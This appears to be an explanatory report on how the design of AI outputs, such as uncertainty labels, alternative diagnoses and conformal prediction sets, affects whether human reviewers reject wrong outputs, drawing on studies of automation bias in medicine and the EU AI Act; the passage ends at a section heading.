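# Designing AI outputs that human reviewers can cheaply and credibly reject

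## Why reviewers accept AI outputs they should reject

Many organisations that use AI have a person, the reviewer, decide whether to use, change or reject the system's outputs before they take effect. For example, a physician reads a language model's draft reply to a patient, a radiologist confirms or changes a suggested reading of a scan, or a programmer approves generated code. This review protects people only if reviewers reject the outputs that are wrong. Experiments in medicine and aviation have found that they often do not, and researchers have begun to study which features of an output make it easy or hard to reject when it is wrong.

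Biro and colleagues tested the point on doctors' correspondence in a 2025 *npj Digital Medicine* study. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the team gave 20 practising primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send" in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

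In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each of four wrong drafts, and physicians missed two thirds of the errors on average. Only one physician addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each wrong draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that logs edits as proof of careful review would have counted those physicians as careful.

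Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use. The study was small, and a bad reply could not have harmed a real patient. Every physician also worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing alone.

### Four outcomes of a review

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts it or rejects it, which gives four possible results.

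| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrongful rejection |
| **Output is wrong** | Missed error | Justified rejection |

An edit counts as a rejection here if it removes the error. A physician who softens the tone of a reply but leaves the wrong drug name has missed the error.

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers approve. The approval rate, though, adds together two of the four cells, one good and one bad. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and *w* the share of right outputs that the reviewer refuses. Then:

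approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*) + *p* × *m*

An approval rate alone cannot determine three unknowns: the share of outputs that are wrong, how often the reviewer approves wrong outputs, and how often the reviewer refuses sound ones. In Biro's exercise, four of 18 drafts were wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve the 14 sound drafts. A reviewer who catches no errors could also approve 14, made up of the four wrong drafts and ten sound ones, so both would have an approval rate of 78%. The approval rate is even less useful when errors are rare. If one output in a hundred is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and a reviewer who approves everything unread approves 100%.

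A low approval rate is no easier to interpret. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians used available AI drafts only about 20% of the time, based on more than 55,000 patient messages sent between October 2023 and August 2024. They may have been catching errors, but they may equally have disliked the style or found it quicker to type two lines of their own.

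Wrongful rejections deserve as much attention as missed errors, because good AI advice can be very useful. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a Swedish screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, by contrast, physicians with access to the model GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The gap between 76% and 92% includes correct advice that the physicians rejected or failed to get from the model. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious will miss fewer errors but also reject more good advice. Psychologists therefore measure discrimination (d′), the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, separately from the criterion (c), the general readiness to reject.

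### What it costs to say no

To stop a wrong output from doing harm, a reviewer has to find the error, carry out a different decision, and sometimes defend that decision to someone else. Each step takes effort, and a design that makes one easier may not make the others easier.

The time and effort a reviewer needs to find an error varied a good deal among Biro's four drafts. A reviewer can catch a misspelt drug name by looking at the patient's medication list, and can check the vaccination advice against current guidance. The error in the stomach-bug reply was harder to find. The reply gave a generic answer about stomach viruses and left out a diagnosis, so physicians had to go back to the patient's message with that diagnosis already in mind. Five of the 20 physicians flagged the error.

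A reviewer who finds an error still has to fix it. An override, a decision that goes against what the AI recommended, can mean rewriting a letter, ordering another test or starting a piece of code again. Researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A physician who expects this has a motive to send a mediocre draft as it is, and an equally strong motive to ignore all the drafts, including sound ones.

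Reviewers may also accept an output because a supervisor, a patient or a court could later ask why they rejected it. If a radiologist dismisses a warning that later proves correct, both the warning and her decision to dismiss it are on file. Researchers disagree about whether reviewers give way because of the machine's authority, but either way, a reviewer who can cite only a feeling is in a weak position to defend a rejection.

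A rejection is cheap when the reviewer can find the error and override the output with little time and effort. It is credible when it rests on grounds that a third party would accept, such as a failed check, so that the decision stands. A rejection can have one of these properties without the other. Dismissing an alert with one click is cheap but provides no grounds for the decision. A full second opinion from another specialist provides excellent grounds, but nobody will go to that much effort for the fortieth message of the day.

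### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI outputs, whatever the cause. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. A reviewer who lacks that evidence needs a different design from a reviewer who has it but does not use it.

The term "automation bias" comes from research on pilots in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished errors of commission, where the user follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no cue came. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an example of commission in which pilots flew a simulated trip with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.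 They were told beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system gave a false fire warning, almost all of them shut down the engine. The article acknowledges that self-doubt may explain this better than faith in the computer, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt his own understanding before he doubts the software.

Clinicians also accept wrong outputs from tools much older than language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes another study, in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a diagnostic system's wrong advice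 in 6% of cases. This is far below Biro's two thirds, but it counts only people who gave up a right answer, which is the purest form of automation bias. Most of Biro's physicians may never have reached the right answer. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that much overreliance begins with errors nobody looked for.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, fits that reading and is the best-known experiment from before language models entered the clinic. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the images when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was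 wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but even this group was wrong on more than half of the images with bad suggestions.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later study that hints at how this happens. When the AI wrongly gave no warning of a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) dropped from 71% to 39%, and they fixed their eyes on those cases less often and for less time. Looking less is a different failure from seeing the cancer and then deferring to the AI. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once near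 the end of a shift. Biro's team offered a similar explanation for their own result, that reviewers may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

### Training did not remove the problem

An obvious remedy is to teach reviewers that AI systems make mistakes. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who already had this training in a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI*. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted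 errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning: the list of candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% on average and the group with sound advice 84.9%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points for the single most likely diagnosis. Using the model was optional, and *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* in NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it. If the averages cover all six cases and the three sound recommendations did no harm, the loss on the three flawed cases was roughly double the average difference.

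The trial had no group working without AI. Its control group received correct advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm done by wrong recommendations with the help that correct ones would have given. Physicians working alone might also have scored close to 73%. The trial didn't include untrained physicians either, so the course may have helped, but not enough. Sánchez is similarly cautious about the wider evidence, because the studies that found harm from reliance on AI are single studies or limited in design, and they do not settle how large or lasting the harm is. The trial does show that trained physicians who were free to ignore the AI did markedly worse when its advice was wrong than when it was right, which is reason enough for concern if you are counting on human review.

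### What European law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and safety components in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. According to the text in the Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to halt the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it,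 with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, and an amending regulation of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I (previously 2 August 2027). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists the same dates for the oversight article.

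Article 14 of the AI Act gives reviewers the power to reject AI outputs but does much less to address how hard that power is to use. Biro's physicians could have rewritten any draft they liked, and Qazi's had spent 20 hours on the subject the law wants overseers to be aware of. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the Act for concentrating on the providers of AI systems and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. Much will depend on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A provider could pass a checklist by showing that an override button exists, but it would take an experiment to show whether people press it when they should.

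### Four proposals for the output itself

If awareness and formal power are not enough, the output or the screen around it has to help reviewers reject errors, and designers have four main ideas for doing this. The first is to state how uncertain the output is, so that reviewers can save their scrutiny for doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, a notice of the model's benchmark accuracy together with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case raised reasoning scores by 7.6 points. The second is to show alternatives next to the answer, so that a reviewer facing the stomach-bug reply would also see diabetic ketoacidosis and have to choose. The third is to break the output into claims that reviewers can check quickly against a source, a test or a patient's record, which also gives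 them a failed check to cite if they reject it. The fourth is to make refusing a recommendation take no more clicks, forms or explanations than accepting it.

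## Stating how uncertain the output is

The main argument for stating uncertainty is that it saves reviewers time by showing them where to look. A physician with 40 drafts to approve can't check each one against the patient's record, but if the screen marks the five most likely to be wrong, she can spend her time on those. She may also find it easier to overrule an answer that opens with "I'm not sure", because overruling one that reads as settled fact can feel like contradicting an expert. If someone later asks why she rejected the answer, she can point to the stated doubt. That is a weaker justification than a failed check, because an output with a stated 60% chance of being right is still more likely right than wrong.

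The best-known early evidence comes from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups had help from a fictional AI search engine whose answers were wrong half the time, and a fourth had no AI. The first group saw answers with no added expressions of uncertainty. For the second, half of the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The third saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but".

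When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it 74.8% of the time instead of 80.9%, and the share of correct final answers rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that people accepted about 52% of the AI's wrong answers instead of 67%, and still accepted nearly all of its right ones. Impersonal wording had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People without any AI answered 74.2% correctly, so the expressions of doubt mostly undid the harm from a very unreliable system.

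The researchers placed these phrases at random on right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Within the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on answers with the phrase (75.7%) and without it (73.6%). Reading some answers that expressed doubt seems to have made people more careful with all of them. That is useful, but it doesn't help the physician with 40 drafts tell which ones are likely to be wrong.

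### Why calibration is not enough

A signal must carry information about individual outputs to show the reviewer where to look. Designers usually aim for calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the output is right. For instance, 80% of the outputs marked 80% should be right. Suppose that 20 of 100 drafts are wrong, and that two systems mark the 100 drafts as follows.

| | Drafts | Stated confidence | Wrong drafts |
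|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| **System B** | 50 | 98% | 1 |
| | 50 | 62% | 19 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated. Under System A, a reviewer with time to check 50 drafts has to choose them at random and will find about ten errors. Under System B, she can check the 50 drafts marked 62% and will find 19.

Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. System A scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and System B scores 0.78. If System B's labels were 70% and 20% instead, they would be badly calibrated, but the reviewer would still find the same 19 errors. Good calibration would also help the reviewer decide whether the other 50 drafts are worth checking.

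Engineers can repair calibration without improving how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece in words and an AI model picks it out from 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 53% of the time, while its internal probabilities averaged 97%. Rescaling the probabilities brought the average down to 53%, but the AUROC, which measures separation, went from 0.64 to 0.62. Filling the board with look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' stated uncertainty. Confidence tended to move to one wrong look-alike instead of spreading across several.

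Another 210 people then read recorded exchanges from the task and decided whether to accept each placement. Only 36% of the placements were right. Most of these participants could not see the board and had to judge by the AI's message.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
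| Description, with doubt stated only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with doubt stated when the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

In the third condition, the researchers used the correct answers to attach an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong placements. This worked almost as well as letting people see the board, but no real system has the correct answers. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the doubt went, people accepted only 49% of the correct placements it flagged, against 87% of the same placements without the flag. This was a hard test, because the model's confidence on these placements was no better than chance at separating right from wrong (AUROC 0.5). The result still shows what happens when a designer adds expressions of doubt without first checking that they fall on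 the incorrect outputs.

### Ways to show doubt

A system can show uncertainty by attaching one number to the whole output, describing the uncertainty in words, highlighting uncertain words, labeling each claim separately, or declining to answer.

Readers disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks precise. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others the share that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she "wouldn't need to do that".

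Doubt expressed in words is easier to understand, and people respond to it strongly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The gap between the extremes is far too large to be chance, but all the figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may mean little.

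Highlighting the uncertain parts of an output has had mixed results. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes two experiments from 2023. Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted words that the model had given a low probability in answers about cars. This more than doubled users' accuracy, especially where the model had made a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried the same kind of highlighting on AI-written code and found it no more helpful than no highlighting. When they instead highlighted the parts that a programmer would probably need to edit, programmers finished faster, made more targeted changes and wrote code that did better on tests.

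The probability a model assigns to a word is a poor guide to whether the word is wrong. A correct word can have a low probability if several others would have worked equally well, and a wrong word can have a high one. Reviewers want to know what will need changing, and a prediction of edits is closer to that.

Separate labels suit long outputs that mix solid claims with guesses. A system can also abstain by withholding its answer or asking a question, so that the reviewer has nothing to approve by accident. Models rarely do this. In tests by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked twice as often on instructions where the AI in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece (22.3% against 11.1%), so its questions were at least partly well targeted.

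### More detail did not make people more accurate

A confidence score for each claim or word seems likely to help reviewers, because it narrows down where an error might be. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 American adults, nearly all with degrees and none with a medical job. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of AI-written answers, four of which were wrong. They could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

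Everyone read the same answer text, and only the display of uncertainty varied between four groups of 48. The first group saw none. The second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third saw what the researchers call relation-level uncertainty, a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw token-level uncertainty, with darker red shading on words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

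| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Single score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people accepted more answers without getting better at telling which ones were wrong. This may be because most words in a fluent answer have little or no shading, and an answer with little shading looks reliable.

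Showing a score for each argument did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. Participants opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. One participant in this group saw no need to verify because the tool had already summarised all the key information.

The fall in searching looks less worrying because the scores seem to have reduced searching mainly when the AI was right. People who saw scores for each argument searched on 15.7% of questions when the AI was right and 33.9% when it was wrong. The group without any scores showed no significant difference between the two.

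Even so, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. The uncertainty scores came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers deliberately left the single score and the word probabilities uncalibrated to reflect common practice, and acknowledge that better signals might change people's behaviour. The questions were also very hard for people without medical training, and pointing reviewers to a possible error doesn't help much if they can't recognise it. One participant who reported checking carefully on the web, and was very confident in the result, got only half of the answers right.

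### When to show a prediction

Designers also have to decide which outputs a person should review and whether the reviewer should see the AI's prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment on both questions. In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned more for accurate answers. Each statement appeared next to GPT-4o's probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities by sorting the model's raw scores into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its bin.

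Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, about the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI. They did well when the AI was unsure, correctly classifying 62% of the statements it gave a 50% probability of being true. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI gave a 100% probability than on those it gave 50%. So people put less effort into the confident predictions and still wrongly rejected many of them.

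The main cause was participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. In contrast, earlier research also led by Agarwal found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in themselves. Professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do.

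The researchers turn these results into a rule for when to show a prediction. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see *x*. Following the AI gives an accuracy of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Human review therefore improves on the AI only where

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

which in this experiment meant values of *x* between 0.33 and 0.69.

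Whether to show reviewers the exact probability depends on the shape of *V*. If the designer hides the individual probabilities, reviewers know only the average for a group of statements. If *V* is convex (curves upwards), reviewers are at least as accurate when they see each probability as when they know only the average, so the designer should show them all. The estimated *V* was convex. If confident predictions had made reviewers put in much less effort, *V* could have curved downwards, and a vaguer signal would have worked better.

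A second stage with new participants tested five policies.

| What people saw | Who decided the confident cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | People | 68.9% |
| One of three probabilities | People | 72.5% |
| The exact probability | People | 72.3% |
| Only the average probability of the cases left to them | AI | 74.7% |
| The exact probability | AI | 74.9% |

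Under the first policy, people knew only that 65.4% of all the statements were true. Like System A's labels, this figure is calibrated but does not help distinguish true statements from false ones. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower than with the exact probabilities. Showing three levels worked as well as showing exact numbers, which suggests that a simple traffic-light label can be enough.

If a person has to make every decision, these results favour showing the AI's prediction every time. If the AI can decide the cases it is confident about on its own, showing its prediction on the rest hardly matters, since the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. There may even be a reason to hide the prediction on doubtful cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items that went to people because a model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong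 on 76 of them, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

Average accuracy hides the errors that get through when the AI decides the cases it is confident about. Just above the 69% threshold, almost a third of the statements that the AI accepts as true are false, and no human reviews them. That may be tolerable for Wikipedia trivia but not for diagnoses, and it would be hard to reconcile with the human oversight that European law will require for high-risk uses.

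### Does the signal replace the check?

Critics of uncertainty displays worry about wrong outputs that carry no warning. Reviewers who are used to seeing doubtful outputs marked may assume that unmarked ones are correct, and so may miss more of these errors than they would if no outputs were marked.

There is good evidence that people check less when a signal is reassuring. The fact-checkers spent less time on confident predictions, and scores for each argument led people to open fewer links. In a user study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their own decisions depended more on the AI's stated certainty than on whether its advice was correct. The differences were small, at 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

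The evidence that this leads to worse decisions is thinner. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much the loss of effort damaged people's own judgment, apart from any help the AI gave them. When the AI rated a statement less than 25% likely to be true, people's own judgment became 2.7 percentage points less accurate, compared with 0.1 points across all statements. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. In the puzzle experiment, people accepted 62% of the wrong placements missed by flags based on the model's own uncertainty, compared with 56% when no placement carried a flag. Critics predict this pattern, but the gap is small and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance.

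The largest experiment, by Warren and colleagues, involved 5,151 American AI users. Each read one right or wrong chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw a label showing high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. Average ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, so the arbitrary labels affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

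People's trust varied little whether they saw confidence labels, percentages or sources, and the difference was undetectable once they learned whether the answer was right. Their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points when they had seen high confidence, compared with 0.41 when they had seen low confidence. Participants rated the answers but didn't have to act on them, so the experiment didn't measure how many confident errors they would have let through.

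On this evidence, the critics are right that reviewers can come to rely on a signal instead of checking. The harm measured so far is modest, but it could grow as signals improve. If 98% of the drafts marked as confident are sound, a busy reviewer has good reason not to check them, and the one wrong draft among System B's confident 50 will probably go out. Better calibration through training would not help her find it, because it would look the same on the screen as the other 49. An organisation can limit the damage by having someone check a random sample of confident outputs.

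The output can also give reviewers something to compare with what they already know. In the puzzle experiment, adding a precise description of the chosen piece, with no statement of doubt, cut acceptance of wrong placements from 78% to 57% and left acceptance of right ones unchanged.

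## Showing alternatives next to the answer

Rejecting an answer is easier when a better one is already on the screen. The physicians in Biro's study had to think of diabetic ketoacidosis themselves when they read the reply about a stomach bug. If the screen had also shown ketoacidosis, they would only have had to compare it with the patient's message and choose between the two answers. A physician who had to defend rejecting the first answer could also have pointed out that her diagnosis was on the system's own list.

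A model's second choice can be worth seeing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 listed the five most likely diagnoses for each of 20 patients. The first diagnosis was right for 13 patients and the second for three more, so a reader who always knew which of the two to pick would have scored 80%, compared with 65% for one who always took the first. For the other four patients, the right diagnosis was not on the list.

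Designers can show alternatives in several forms, which ask different things of the reviewer.

| Form | What a reviewer of the stomach-bug reply might see |
|---|---|
| **Ranked list** | Stomach virus first, ketoacidosis second, food poisoning third |
| **Unranked set with a coverage guarantee** | "Stomach virus or ketoacidosis", from a method whose sets contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time |
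| **Evidence for and against** | The symptoms that fit each diagnosis and those that don't, with no recommendation |
| **Opposing argument** | The draft reply, and a second model's case for ketoacidosis |

### Radiologists and ranked lists

The ranked list has done badly in the most direct test so far. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to four groups. Each radiologist read the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a short description and one or two scans, and typed a diagnosis. The first group worked without AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

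| What radiologists saw | Radiologists | Model's first answer right | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the model's explanation was right or wrong. Only step-by-step reasoning led to significantly better performance than working without AI. Radiologists shown a ranked list followed a wrong first answer more than twice as often as those shown the answer alone, the opposite of what we would expect if alternatives helped reviewers reject wrong answers.

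Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop considering others. They cite older research in which people using fault trees, diagrams of the ways something can go wrong, tended to overlook missing branches. They argue that step-by-step reasoning leaves physicians free to think of other diagnoses and gives them steps to compare with what they know.

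### How much of the difference came from the list?

GPT-4 wrote a separate output for each group, and these outputs differed in accuracy as well as format. A radiologist who always copied the first answer would have scored 80% with step-by-step reasoning and 65% with a list. That 15-point gap is larger than the 9.7-point gap observed between the two groups.

The figures for wrong answers also rest on very few cases: seven with a list, five with a bare answer and four with reasoning. The cases were not all the same, and some wrong answers are easier to accept than others. In an example from Spitzer and colleagues' paper, a woman had an eye melanoma that had spread to her liver and spine. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma. A radiologist could easily accept that answer, because a cancer had spread and only the type was wrong. A few near misses of this kind among the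 seven could account for much of the difference.

The researchers also compared the groups using only cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists with a list scored 95.8%, those with reasoning 94.0%, those with a bare answer 89.6% and those without AI 77.6%, so step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list. But the list group usually followed wrong answers, so it could hardly have scored 95.8% unless the model was right on nearly all of these cases. The comparison therefore suggests that lists do no harm when the first answer is right, but it provides little evidence about whether they help reviewers reject wrong answers.

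Reasoning still did better than the list in a regression that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, but the regression could not adjust for how tempting each error was. These results give reason to suspect that a ranked list makes wrong first answers harder to reject, but seven cases are too few to establish it.

### Sets with a coverage guarantee

A list of five possible answers stays the same length whether the case is easy or hard. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers whose size can vary from case to case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version.

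1. Collect *n* past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A high score means that the truth would have surprised the model.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold *q*.
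4. For a new case, show every answer for which 1 − *p* is no higher than *q*.

With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives a stomach virus 70%, ketoacidosis 20% and appendicitis 6%, the reviewer sees the first two. When it gives a stomach virus 95%, she sees only the stomach virus.

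The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new case comes from the same mix of cases as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among theirs, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90, which puts the right answer in the set.

That 90% is an average over many cases, but people often mistakenly apply it to the case in front of them. If nine in ten patients are adults and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of them, the sets could contain it for only 45% of children and the average would still be 90%. Hullman and colleagues also point out that a set does not indicate which of its members is more likely, so reviewers have to find their own way of choosing. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such sets with the labels that several experts gave to the same images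 of cervical cells. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones, which a reviewer would have to spend time ruling out.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people got no help, a model's top three answers, or a conformal set, which lists more answers when the model is less sure. Participants named objects in awkward photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. The researchers hid the model's ranking and probabilities. In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three answers. The researchers had matched the two kinds of set on how often they contained the right answer, so the benefit came from the conformal sets' varying length, which left people fewer options when the model was sure and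 let them see when it was unsure.

The model's top answer was right for 83.3% of the photographs, while the conformal set contained the right answer for 94.1% and averaged only 1.68 options. So for at least one photograph in ten, the top answer was wrong but the set included the right one. But the trial had no group that saw a single answer, so it didn't test whether a wrong answer is easier to reject when it's shown in a set than when it's shown alone.

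*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared conformal sets with showing people the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers. On easy images, people with conformal sets were no more accurate than the others, and sometimes less accurate. On images unlike those the model was trained on, the sets had some advantage, especially when they were small. This is a problem for the method because a set grows when the model is unsure, which is when a reviewer most needs help.

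### Should reviewers have to choose from the set?

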